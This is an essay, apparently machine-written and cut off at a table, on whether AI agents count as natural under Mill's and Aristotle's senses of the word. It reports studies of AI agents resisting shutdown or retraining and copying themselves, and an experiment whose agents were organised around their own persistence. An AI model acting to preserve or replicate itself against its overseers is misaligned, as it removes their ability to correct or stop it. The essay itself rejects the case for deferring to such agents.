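# Whether Advanced AI Agents Are Part of Nature, and What That Implies for Their Goals

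## What do "nature" and "natural" mean when the question is asked of machines?

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Companies already use AI agents for programming, office work and research, and in tests some act to avoid being shut down or replaced. Living things also act to stay alive, and some writers hold that AI agents that protect their own existence would be as natural as beavers or bacteria. A few conclude that people should give way to them.

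The debate conflates two claims. The first is a classification, that advanced AI agents are part of nature. The second is a norm, that people should therefore let them develop and decide without interference, or give them some particular set of goals. A person can accept the classification and reject the norm. In *The “artificial” distinction*, the mathematician David Spivak (2022) asks why human products should count as any less natural than termite mounds. He suggests that mathematics would improve if its practitioners saw people as part of the natural world, but does not suggest that anyone should defer to a machine.

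People easily slide from the classification to the norm because the word "natural" carries approval. In *On Nature* (1874), John Stuart Mill observed that most people take "according to nature" as a strong argument that something is good. Mill denied that this ethical use gives the word an extra meaning, because those who tell others to follow nature believe they are giving information about what the standard of conduct is, not merely saying that people ought to do what they ought to do. The norm therefore needs its own argument (Mill rejected the usual ones), and nobody can assess that argument without knowing which meaning of "nature" it relies on.

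### Four senses of the word

Mill first defined the nature of a particular thing, such as water, fire or an animal, as the sum of its powers and properties. These include how it acts on other things, how they act on it and, if it is sentient, what it can feel. Water's nature, for example, includes boiling at 212 degrees Fahrenheit at sea-level pressure. He then defined nature as a whole as the sum of the powers and properties of all things, which covers what could happen as well as what does. In this **inclusive sense**, nature is everything that exists and happens according to the laws of the world, including people and their products.

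Mill argues that people only move things into position so that existing forces can act on them, and that the planning and muscular effort behind the moving are powers of nature too. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree that the wind has blown into the water, and a steam engine runs on the ordinary expansive force of steam. Mill therefore concludes that "everything which is artificial is natural". A data centre fits Mill's description well. Engineers arrange silicon, copper and electric current, and what the machines then do follows from the properties of those materials in that arrangement.

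Mill saw that this definition clashes with ordinary speech, which opposes the natural to the artificial, so he gave a second one. In the **contrast sense**, nature is what exists or happens without deliberate human action. Mill's sentence has two wordings that are not equivalent, "without the agency" of man and "without the voluntary and intentional agency" of man. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* shows the difference. People who walk every day from the kitchen to the vegetable garden tread a path without meaning to. The path is outside nature under the first wording, because human agency produced it, but inside nature under the second, because nobody intended it. The definition of the contrast sense given here follows the second wording.

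Two more senses matter for machines. In the **inner-source sense**, which comes from Aristotle, a natural thing has within itself the source of its change and rest, as a geranium does and a clay pot does not. In the **characteristic sense**, the nature of a thing is what things of its kind typically are and do. Mill started from a similar but broader sense that included every power a thing has, whereas everyday talk of a thing's nature covers only the typical ones. Artefacts have natures in the characteristic sense. For example, it is in the nature of a thermostat to turn the heating on when the room cools. Self-preservation could therefore be in the nature of goal-seeking machines even if no such machine is natural in the contrast sense.

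### How old the disagreement is

This ambiguity is much older than computers. *What does 'nature' mean?* (Ducarme and Couvet, 2020) traces the word from the Greek *phusis*, which comes from a verb meaning "to grow", through the Latin *natura*, which comes from a verb meaning "to be born". Greek writers already used *phusis* for both the process of growth and its result. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle listed four meanings: the generation of growing things, the element they grow from, the source of their movement, and the matter that composes them. Cicero later contrasted nature with culture, and Christian writers came to describe nature as something God had created and given to people for their use.

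Modern Western dictionaries still define nature in conflicting ways. Ducarme and Couvet sort the current definitions into four groups and give each its opposite, which is the quickest way to tell them apart. In the contrast sense, nature is material reality independent of human activity, and its opposite is culture or artifice. In the inclusive sense, it is the whole universe, including people, and its opposite is the supernatural or the unreal. In the characteristic sense, it is the essence of a thing, and its opposite is denaturation. In the fourth sense, it is a force at the core of life and change, and its opposite is inertia. This last sense resembles Aristotle's inner source, though Ducarme and Couvet associate it with Heraclitus, Hegel, Nietzsche and Darwin. When a text claims that AI is natural, a reader can ask what would count as unnatural. If only the supernatural or the unreal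 would, the claim uses the inclusive sense.

Ducarme and Couvet also call the sense that opposes nature to humans "rare and recent". Their own history suggests a qualification, since Aristotle distinguished things that grow from things made by craft, and Cicero drew a similar distinction. The idea that people themselves stand outside nature does look recent. For Aristotle, a potter was natural but a pot was not. By the same distinction, a computer is artificial, though the engineers who build it are entirely within nature.

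People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what is natural. Ducarme and Couvet borrow an example from Larrère and Larrère about Christmas trees. A plastic tree is more artificial than a spruce from a plantation, which is less natural than a spruce from a regrown forest, which in turn is less natural than one from a primary forest. Someone who wants a sharp boundary will accept only the last of these. An Aristotelian will accept any spruce, since each grows by itself, and a follower of Descartes can add that the plastic tree consists of the same atoms as the others. No further study of the trees would settle the matter. Scientists seldom declare which sense they mean, either: Ducarme and Couvet counted 7,291 scientific papers from 1990 to 2015 with "nature" in the title and report that none defined it. (Many of those titles presumably speak of "the nature of" something, which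 is the characteristic sense and causes less trouble.)

### Naturalism is a separate thesis

Philosophers also use "naturalism" and "naturalistic", which concern a different question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), the term has no very precise meaning, but its core is the view that reality contains nothing supernatural. One part of the view concerns what exists, and the other gives science a general authority over how to investigate the world. The great majority of contemporary philosophers accept naturalism in this broad form.

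Naturalism is a claim about the world and could be false, whereas the four senses are meanings of a word. Naturalists and theists who reject naturalism can both call a hurricane natural and a thermostat artificial, because that distinction doesn't depend on whether anything supernatural exists. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper that treats AI alignment as a social contract, discusses a "naturalistic" account of free will, meaning one in which free will requires no supernatural powers that a non-biological agent could never have. A machine could have free will on this account, but that would not make it natural in the contrast sense.

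*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) uses "natural" in a more unusual way, so that which properties count as natural depends on the kind of being. On this proposal, empathy is natural for humans because it is a neurobiological state, and a classifier of data patterns is natural for an AI system because it can be fully specified in computational terms. The proposal combines naturalism with something like the characteristic sense. It may help to sort theories of ethics, but it cannot settle whether AI systems belong to nature, since it applies a different standard to each kind of being.

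### Artefacts, agents and self-preservation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition of an artefact as something that someone makes intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose. Wood shavings are not artefacts because the carver meant to make the carving, not the shavings. A stick thrown for a dog is not an artefact because nobody has altered it, and scraps of paper that someone tears up for no reason are not artefacts because they have no purpose. Software can be an artefact even though it is intangible.

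The definition does not mention humans, which is an advantage when applying it to machines. Bui (2025) points out in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that if "artificial" meant "made by humans", an AI system built by aliens would not be artificial. The contrast sense does mention humans, so it would count the alien system as natural, like the hurricane. Few people would want to say that, which suggests that people care about whether something was deliberately designed, whoever designed it.

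"Artificial" also differs from "non-biological", since storms are non-biological but natural, and farms are full of living things but made by people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines artificial intelligence in its glossary as "Non-biological intelligence", which describes what the intelligence is made of.

Definitions of "AI agent" vary more. The same glossary describes an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applies four tests instead of choosing among the rival definitions. A system must work with little supervision, pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into smaller ones, change its environment directly instead of only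 conversing, and adapt to new and loosely specified tasks. A thermostat works unsupervised and changes the temperature of a room, but it fails the other two tests because it has one fixed task and no smaller goals. It comes closer to meeting the looser description from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs.

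Some philosophers would require much more of an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude that current large language models, the text-trained systems at the core of most AI agents, are not agents at all. The classification debate doesn't depend on settling that dispute. Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying human-like intention, and the ordinary technical sense of "agent" doesn't imply it either.

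The same caution applies to self-preserving agents, meaning agents that act to keep themselves running or their goals unchanged, whatever the cause. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preservation similarly, as what an agent does to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The paper makes no claim about intent, and it attributes the incentive to the agent's objective rather than to a survival instinct, because a system that has been shut down cannot finish its task. It tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access to computing power. The models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, with rates for individual models ranging from 4% to 64%. Such a wide range among systems built in broadly similar ways is a reason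 to be careful about saying what AI agents do "by nature" in the characteristic sense.

Copying is a further step, and it need not involve self-preservation, since an agent might copy itself simply because a user told it to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists autonomous replication and self-preservation as separate properties. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that some models can already replicate from start to finish in simplified tests.

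### Five cases

The table applies the inclusive and contrast senses to five things.

| Case | Natural in the inclusive sense? | Natural in the contrast sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A hurricane | Yes | Yes |
| A beaver dam | Yes | Yes: no human had a part in it |
| A seedless grape | Yes | In part: growers propagate the vine, but the fruit grows by itself |
| A thermostat | Yes | No: people designed it for a purpose |
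| An AI agent that keeps copies of itself running | Yes | The agent, no; the copying, only if nobody intended it |

The row for the beaver dam simplifies the case, because beavers may well build dams intentionally, to create ponds. If so, a dam meets the standard definition of an artefact while still being natural in the contrast sense.

Human and natural contributions to the seedless grape are hard to separate. VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes* explains that the seeds contain no viable embryo, so new vines have to be cloned from old ones. Grapevines also clone themselves in the wild, so growers are exploiting something the plant does anyway. In *Seedless Grapes* (2007), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that domesticated plants have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at once. Seedless fruit still attracts an animal that spreads the plant, namely humans, who do it by taking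 cuttings.

The copying agent's behavior can be artificial under one wording of the contrast sense and natural under the other. People built the agent deliberately, so it is artificial, and so is any copying an operator orders. But suppose developers trained the system only to finish long tasks, and it began to keep spare copies running because an interruption would have stopped the work. Nobody intended those copies. Under Mill's broader wording they are still artificial, because human agency lies behind them. Under the narrower wording they are natural, much as the garden path is, even though the agent that made them is artificial.

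Even that answer depends on what the developers knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether the path would become an artefact once its owner noticed it and approved, or only once the owner began to sweep it clear of leaves. A company that releases its models after seeing them copy themselves in tests is in roughly the owner's position. It did not set out to produce the behaviour, but it had some part in it. The contrast sense therefore has the strange result that how natural the copying is depends on the developers' state of mind.

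The inclusive sense avoids these difficulties because it covers the case in every row. In that sense, a self-copying agent is natural, and so is the thermostat.

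## If people are part of nature, are their machines part of it too?

The inclusive sense makes AI natural by definition, because it covers everything. Many writers want a more informative route to the same conclusion, and they start from the people who build the machines. Their reasoning, here called the continuity argument, runs as follows:

1. Human beings are products of nature.
2. Whatever natural beings make by using their natural capacities is natural.
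3. Human beings make AI systems by using their natural capacities.
4. AI systems are therefore natural.

The conclusion that machines are part of nature follows as long as "natural" has the same meaning throughout the argument. The same reasoning covers any AI systems that other AI systems build. Few people in this debate deny that humans evolved like other animals, or that engineers work with brains and hands that evolution produced. The dispute is over the premise that natural beings make only natural things.

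### Versions of the argument

The simplest argument that machines are part of nature compares human products with those of other animals. Spivak uses the example of termite mounds, and Vogel (2003), in *The Nature of Artifacts*, asks why the products of one natural species should fall outside nature. Spivak adds that the concept of artificiality is itself a human product, which no squirrel would apply to its own behaviour. That is true but proves little, since people also invented the distinction between metals and non-metals, and that distinction is real. Spivak also guesses that people who see themselves as separate from nature end up making more artificial things. He offers no evidence, and the guess only makes sense if some products really are more artificial than others.

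In *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective*, Havlík (2018) asks whether AI is unnatural and therefore dangerous, or a continuation of a natural human tendency towards creativity. Havlík draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who explains minds and purposes as products of an evolutionary process that itself had no mind or purpose. On the resulting view, which does not put humans at the centre, the distinction between natural and artificial disappears, and evolution and engineering form a single process that creates intelligence.

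Havlík also discusses the objection that "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms, because intelligence requires autonomy and an artefact's purposes only derive from its designer's. Havlík finds Dennett's answer convincing. Dennett argues that a mind can be autonomous even though its purposes derive from something else, as he thinks human purposes derive from natural selection. If Dennett is right, an artefact could have a mind of its own, but it would still be an artefact. A natural tendency towards creativity doesn't make the creations natural either. "Natural" there has the characteristic sense, meaning typical of human beings, and a tendency can be typical of human beings even if the things it leads them to make are artificial.

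The astrobiologist Sara Walker presents the boldest version of this view in *AI Is Life*. Technology would not exist without humans, and humans would not exist without earlier organisms, so Walker places technology in a lineage that began with the origin of life about 3.8 billion years ago. ChatGPT required a line of apes whose descendants developed language, just as ravens required dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers. Walker grants that software companies choose what to make, while ravens did not choose to have wings, but she holds that technological development and biological evolution rely on the same principles of selection and may differ only in how directed they are.

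Walker defines "life" as every object that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection. She thinks definitions based on individual organisms fail, because requiring self-reproduction excludes viruses and requiring energy consumption includes fire. She reserves "alive" for things that are actively carrying out evolution and selection. A dead cat is therefore life but not alive, and presumably so is a pencil. A language model also counts as life under this definition, but whether it is alive is a separate question.

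Unlike the inclusive sense, Walker's category excludes some things. A thermostat is life in her sense, but a hurricane is not, because storms form on planets with no life. "AI is life" and "AI is natural" are therefore different claims, since a hurricane is natural but falls outside the lineage.

### Do natural beings make only natural things?

People also use their evolved abilities to make plastic bags and nuclear weapons. If whatever natural beings make is natural, so are these. The Breakthrough Institute's *On Naturalness* says it takes little thought to reach this conclusion: everything consists of stardust, a jackhammer is no less natural than a chimpanzee's digging stick, and all origins are natural. But if all origins are natural, having a natural origin does not distinguish AI from anything else.

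The argument is still useful as a reply to Havlík's initial worry that AI is dangerous because it is an unnatural intrusion into the world. But being natural doesn't make AI safe, since a nuclear weapon is natural in exactly the same way.

A further difficulty is that the argument also works in reverse. Gecow (2010), in *The differences between natural and artificial life*, starts from human artefacts and moves by small steps to a bird's nest, an anthill and a snail shell, then to a tooth, a bone, the heart and finally a protein. Gecow finds no threshold where artificiality stops, so every part of an organism counts as an artefact in a broad sense, with natural selection in place of the designer's intention. The continuity between beavers and engineers can therefore support "everything in a living body is artificial" about as well as "everything people make is natural", and it does not settle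 which label to use.

The better response is to ask what the boundary between natural and artificial was for. Gecow quotes the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who defines artefacts as "objects intentionally made to serve a given purpose" and natural objects as those that come into being without human intervention. This contrast sense of "natural" concerns how a thing came about. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker, 2009) explains what it means for a thing to depend on intention. A driver's licence, a wedding or a carburettor could not exist in a world without beings that have beliefs, desires and intentions, although the same paper and metal could. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of Baker's view, a cosmic ray strikes a sheet of scrap metal and turns it red with white lettering, but the sheet is not a stop sign even if it looks exactly like one.

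Because an artefact has an intended function, it can malfunction. Baker counts a failure as a malfunction when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for its purpose, in the conditions it was designed for, and it does not work, so a car that has run out of petrol has not malfunctioned. An AI agent can malfunction, but a hurricane cannot, because nobody meant it to do anything. Engineers investigating an agent's behaviour can therefore compare it with what its developers built it to do. Baker sets biological functions aside, so her account leaves open whether a failing heart is malfunctioning.

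All of this is consistent with the view that humans are part of nature, which Baker held. In *Nature Naturalized*, Moriarty defends the distinction between nature and the products of culture for environmentalists who believe that the same laws govern humans and everything else. Some critics think the distinction is left over from a time when people saw themselves as separate from nature and superior to it. Moriarty replies that it implies neither separateness nor superiority. Whether something originated in someone's intention is a fact about the world, as is the origin of a rock. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by origin, although both are wholly natural in the inclusive sense.

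The continuity argument therefore depends on a shift in the meaning of "natural". In the inclusive sense, natural beings make only natural things, but so does everything else. In the contrast sense, that premise is false, because people are natural but what they deliberately make is not.

It is awkward to rely on Baker for large conclusions about this. She thought the distinction between things that depend on minds and things that don't was coherent but "vastly overrated" by philosophers, since carburettors are as real as rocks. She also had doubts about the distinction between natural and artificial things, partly because of genetic engineering. Her definition sorts things by origin, and she did not think one kind ranked above the other.

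### Degrees of artificiality

Each part of Baker's definition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, although the wording suggests that a thing either is an artefact or is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who brings a shell home from the beach to use as a paperweight. Carrying it home hardly seems to modify it, polishing it clearly does, and washing it falls somewhere in between. A stone that people use as a hammer soon becomes round from the blows, though nobody meant to shape it. Domestic animals are even harder to classify. The philosopher Siipi reports that J. Baird Callicott called them "living artifacts", yet a breeder only chooses the parents, and the calf grows by itself.

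The seedless grape shows that we often need to ask how natural a thing is, and in which respects, rather than just whether it is natural or artificial. The grape's biological and cultural functions depend on each other, and Sperber concluded from this that "artefact" has no useful definition as a theoretical term. That goes too far, because a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, like the one between hills and mountains. Siipi's *Dimensions of Naturalness* offers a way to ask the question by separating forms of naturalness that rest on a thing's history, its properties and its relations to other things. Some of these forms are all-or-nothing and others are matters of degree.

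A trained AI system is less artificial than a thermostat, judging by how each is made. The thermostat's designer chose nearly every feature of it. A language model's developers choose its architecture, training data and measure of success, but an algorithm sets its billions of numerical weights, and the finished model often has abilities and habits that nobody planned. Trained models are an extreme case of two points Vogel makes: every artefact has more to it than its maker intended, and some makers deliberately leave room for the unpredictable.

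The philosopher Risto Hilpinen uses "residue" for unintended by-products of making things, such as sawdust, and places them between artefacts and natural objects. An agent's unplanned habit of copying itself would fit this category quite well, but the agent itself would not, because somebody set out to build it.

### What language cannot capture

In *Naturalness of Artificial Intelligence*, Romportl (2014) treats what escapes the engineers as the defining feature of nature. He contrasts the Greek ideas of *physis*, what grows of its own accord, and *logos*, speech and reason. He defines the natural as "that which defies being captured by language", and the artificial as that whose essence language fully determines.

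Two tables illustrate the definition. A designer's drawings and the manufacturing details describe almost everything about a white plastic garden table, so it is almost completely artificial. An old rustic wooden table has a size, weight and purpose that words can convey, but also a grain, smell and feel that they can't. Both tables are partly natural and partly artificial. Even the plastic one picks up scratches that aren't in any drawing, and even a wild herb becomes a little less natural when someone points it out as an object, because picking out objects already involves language.

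The application to AI depends on the number of components. An engineer can describe a few simple components, but no person can describe 100 billion that all interact. A machine could produce the description, but Romportl replies that it would be useless to a human reader. A "sentence" of ten million words might capture the root of a plant perfectly if people look at it as a ten-megapixel photograph, but it means nothing to them when read symbol by symbol. Romportl concludes that whatever emerges from such complexity is natural, even when people have designed every component.

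This divides AI into two kinds. In Good Old-Fashioned AI, a programmer writes the rules a system follows and knows why it works, so the system is wholly artificial. In emergent AI, engineers only prepare the material from which intelligence emerges. Romportl compares these engineers to shamans because they know what they did but not what makes the result intelligent. A mind that arose this way would be as natural as a human one.

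Today's trained systems fit the description better than anything that existed in 2014. A developer can publish every weight in a model, and the file is complete, like the ten-million-word sentence, but nobody can learn what the model will do by reading it. By Romportl's test, such a model is therefore largely natural, while the much shorter program that trained it is artificial.

The test does not separate trained systems from written ones. Thousands of programmers may write a large operating system line by line over decades, and no one can give a full account of it either. The test would also make a hydrogen atom less natural than a language model, because physicists can describe the atom more completely than anyone can describe the model. Romportl could answer that language captures the atom without determining what it is. But then the atom would satisfy neither definition, and the natural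 and the artificial would no longer be opposites.

Havlík objects more generally that a distinction based on language is too subjective, because it depends on what our language can grasp, and language changes. Havlík argues that it tracks differences in knowledge and leads to a false division of the objects themselves. If we drew the line this way, a neural network would become slightly less natural each time interpretability researchers worked out what some part of it does, and an old machine would become more natural when its manuals were lost, although neither would have changed.

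The objection succeeds, and Romportl partly concedes it in advance. He allows that the dichotomy may belong to our concepts and not to the world, but defends it as useful. It is useful, because engineers need to know whether anyone understands a system, but "poorly understood" describes that property more plainly than "natural" does. Replacing human language with an objective measure, such as the length of the shortest complete description, would not help, since a disk full of random digits would then be more natural than a forest. Defining the artificial by its origin in intention avoids this weakness, because whether somebody built a thing for a purpose is a fact about the past that no later discovery about how the thing works can change.

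### Nature as a relation between points of view

Voigt (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Anthropocene?*, starts from a view close to Romportl's but reaches a quite different conclusion. Voigt defines the natural as what people can name without needing to be able to describe it properly. This draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that people name a kind from samples and may learn only later what makes something a member of it. People named tigers long before they knew any genetics, and on this account a tiger remains natural after biologists have sequenced its genome. Havlík's objection is therefore weaker against this view. But naming alone cannot distinguish natural things from artificial ones, since someone seeing a thermostat for the first time could name it too.

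Voigt develops a fuller answer through a history of the concept of nature. In Aristotle's inner-source sense, the person who thinks about nature is part of it. Descartes put the thinking subject outside nature, facing a world of bodies that obey mathematical laws. Voigt objects that nobody can state this opposition without a standpoint from which mind and nature are related. This leads Voigt to a relational concept, in which nature is a web of relations between possible points of view, and those who observe and name things can also be observed. Voigt's example is the philosopher Val Plumwood, who was nearly killed by a crocodile and wrote about how readily people in a technological society repress the fact that this can happen to them.

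On this concept, an intelligence is natural to the extent that it can take part in such mutual relations, by recognising that others can have a view of its point of view and by acknowledging theirs. Voigt defines intelligence as the ability to recognise the limits of one's own thinking as problems, and holds that this requires consciousness. The paper therefore considers only strong AI, meaning machines that really are conscious subjects, and does not judge systems that merely act as if they were. Technology becomes artificial in a pejorative sense when it removes a problem so smoothly that its users never have to reflect, but it is not opposed to nature when it supports reflection.

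For Voigt, ancestry does not determine whether an intelligence is natural, which sets this view apart from every version of the continuity argument. Even human intelligence can fail to stay natural. But the view has considerable drawbacks. If nature consists of relations between points of view, then rivers and hurricanes seem to need points of view too, and Voigt accepts a kinship with panpsychism, the theory that mind is present throughout nature. Voigt's "natural" also contains an ideal of how an intelligence should behave, so it cannot serve as a neutral label for sorting machines. A conscious agent that defended its own operation and treated everyone else purely as an obstacle would not be natural in Voigt's sense, however closely its behaviour resembled a bacterium's.

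## Can a machine have within itself the source of its own activity?

AI agents are artificial in the contrast sense because people deliberately build them. Machines have a better chance of counting as natural in Aristotle's inner-source sense, which depends mainly on what makes a thing change, and stop changing, once it exists. An agent that people built might still come to run, repair and renew itself.

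### Aristotle's test

In *Physics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle says that animals, plants and what he considered the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) exist by nature, while beds and coats do not. The change that comes from within a natural thing can be movement from place to place, growth or shrinkage, or a change in quality. A sapling grows to roughly the height of its species and then stops without anyone making it stop, whereas a bed has no tendency of its own to change.

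Aristotle requires a natural thing to have its source of change "in virtue of itself", meaning because of what it is, and not by coincidence. A bed falls when dropped and rots in the damp because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. His example of a coincidence is a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but he has it because he studied medicine, not because he is a patient.

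Antiphon, a Greek thinker of the previous century, had pointed out that if someone planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. On this view, the bed's real nature is its wood, and the carpenter's arrangement is incidental. Aristotle accepts the observation but adds that human beings come from human beings. Living things, unlike beds, pass on their form to their offspring, where form means the organisation that makes something a thing of its kind. He concludes that form has a better claim than matter to be a thing's nature.

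Lifeless things can have an inner source of activity, since fire rises and earth falls by themselves. Thought isn't required either. Spiders and swallows build without deliberating, and Aristotle says that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships the way nature produces things. He then calls the doctor who treats himself the best illustration of nature. This is odd because he had used the same doctor to show what nature is not. Most likely, he means that the doctor resembles nature only in that the same thing causes the change and undergoes it, which is always true of a plant but only accidentally true of the doctor.

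### Who supplies the goals, energy, repairs and copies?

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build something close to a self-maintaining AI agent. The researchers ran six agents based on language models on the open internet for about twelve weeks, without assigning them tasks. Each call to the language model used part of an agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death. Because a language model retains nothing between sessions, each agent kept a long-term memory and wrote files about who it was and how it should act. The software fed these files back in whenever the agent woke.

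One agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self to wake up. Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that a threat to an agent's persistence can reorganise its self-description. They don't take it as proof of a stable identity or claim to have created artificial life.

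The agents' goals are a borderline case under Aristotle's test. Nobody gave the agents a task, but the researchers organised each one around its own persistence and removed or inverted defaults in the underlying software, including a clause against self-preservation. The language models also had tendencies from their training. These origins don't disqualify the agents, because a sapling didn't choose its tendencies either. Aristotle asks whether a tendency belongs to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. A tendency to keep running plausibly belongs to an agent of this design as such, whereas a bed tends to rot only because it is made of wood.

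The agents got their energy and repairs mostly from outside. A plant also depends on outside energy, but it grows the leaves and roots that collect it, whereas these agents drew on a fixed monthly budget. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents did earn a first outside income. People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. One background process could write missing software skills, but it had to refer anything it couldn't build to a human. The agents could therefore rewrite parts of their software, but they depended on people for the computers it ran on.

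Some of the models in Zhou and Freeman's report can replicate themselves. An agent that does so reproduces its form without its matter, since there is now a second agent but no second computer. This is the reverse of Antiphon's planted bed, which reproduces its matter without its form. Aristotle ranks form above matter, so self-copying seems to favour the machine, since agent comes from agent as human comes from human.

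But he also holds that a natural thing's form can be separated from it only in words. A program can actually be separated from any particular computer, and the computer works just as well without it. Much like the wood in a bed, the chips have their own tendencies, which don't include being part of this agent.

### Can people make something that then has a nature?

*AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, Boyd's essay in The New Atlantis, takes up the technologist Brendan McCord's question of whether an artefact could begin to show its own inner principle of change. Boyd's criterion is whether a thing can thrive or fail to thrive. We can tell a scrawny puppy from a robust one, but it makes no sense to ask whether clay is wilting. The form of a haystack only holds the straw together for a while, whereas the form of an organism keeps it stable and makes it grow and reproduce. A screwdriver or a self-driving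 car has only the function that people designed it for.

Boyd then imagines a spacecraft full of robots on a mission of several decades to fetch an asteroid for mining. The colony manages its resources and adjusts to surprises. It leaves some members behind to build new colonies from local materials, a "queen" robot produces both workers and new queens, and after decades the colonies have evolved beyond what their programmers expected. One could compare such a colony to a virus, which evolves but has no metabolism of its own. Boyd prefers the comparison with an ant colony, because an ant colony can do well or badly. The essay's introduction, The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?*, concludes that intelligent machines with bodies would be "in a partial but real sense, an artificial form of life". (Whether that would give them interests that people must respect is a further question.)

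Boyd places robots that can build better robots well in the future. Cooper, in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, thinks existing systems already make the distinction between artefacts and natural substances less clear. A wind-up toy moves only because somebody wound it, but some AI agents act with very little human input. Cooper proposes a spectrum between artefacts and natural substances, along which AI systems can move in either direction. He does not call any of them a natural substance, because none originally arises by nature.

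His main example of self-replication is the xenobot, a tiny robot that scientists made from frog cells. The example is weak because the cells were already alive, so any inner source of change in a xenobot may simply be the cells' own, just as Antiphon's bed sprouts because it is made of wood. Xenobots are therefore not evidence about whether software can have such a source.

Cooper also discusses the objection that an AI could never be fully autonomous, because it would have no basis for changing the final goal its maker gave it. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls this the "finality argument". Cooper replies that AI agents already act independently in ways that other artefacts cannot, and that the argument is open to dispute. Aristotle suggests a simpler answer. An acorn can't change its final goal either, and he treats a constant tendency towards the same end as a mark of natural things.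 An AI with a fixed goal could therefore still have a nature, though the fixed goal might rule out free will.

The Thomist objection, which follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, concerns where the goal comes from. In *The Soul of Humanity*, Octet Collaborative, a Christian group at MIT, contrasts an acorn that becomes an oak with one that eventually becomes a desk. Becoming an oak is part of an acorn's nature, but the desk's form comes from the mind of a craftsman, who imposes it on the wood. Octet Collaborative concludes that AI can never be alive, even if it reproduces and improves itself without human help, because people will always have imposed its order on silicon and other materials.

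Both sides quote Aquinas's comparison of nature to a shipbuilder who could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship. Boyd reads this as an ambition that human makers might one day fulfil. Octet Collaborative emphasizes that Aquinas wrote "as if", and argues that no human shipbuilder can do this and that only God's creative act gives a thing ends of its own.

That is correct about shipbuilders so far, but as a claim about what people could ever make, it rests on a theological premise and has little force for anyone who rejects that premise. Aristotle himself did not think that having an outside maker settles whether a thing is natural. He counts a father as a cause of his child, even though the father is outside the child, and the child is natural because it then develops from within. A Thomist can answer that parents pass on a form they already have, while engineers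 invent a new one. That difference is real, but it applies only to the first generation of Boyd's robots, since the second generation comes from robots.

### Three conditions for agency

Some philosophers of biology have developed a stricter version of the idea that a thing can have within itself the source of its own activity. They start from autopoiesis, in which a system, such as a living cell, continually produces its own parts and boundary. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), trace this tradition back to Aristotle. They compare definitions of "agent" from robotics, computer science and biology, and find that these share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derive three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient.

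Agency requires **individuality**, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock hold together, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on people who want to tell the time. If every agent needed an observer to give it an identity, each observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some things must define themselves, as a cell does by making its own membrane.

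**Being the source of activity.** It seems natural to say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence fail too. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same physical process, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on a weaker requirement, which they write as three equations. In slightly simplified notation:

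- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during some interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment affect each other. The third is asymmetrical because, at certain times, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, in a way that the environment typically does not. The diver's muscles change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. An agent makes such changes repeatedly and systematically.

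**Norms of its own.** A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it isn't directed at a goal. Unlike a planet following the laws of physics, an agent can fail at what it is doing. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the standard of failure must come from the agent's own organisation, not from a designer's wishes. Living things have such standards because they are precarious. A cell that stops working falls apart, so some conditions are good or bad for it even if no one observes them.

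These conditions do not require carbon or cells, so a machine with the right organisation would qualify as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues state that agency is not restricted to living organisms.

### Language models and self-manufacture

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models. The table lists its verdict alongside four cases from the 2009 paper.

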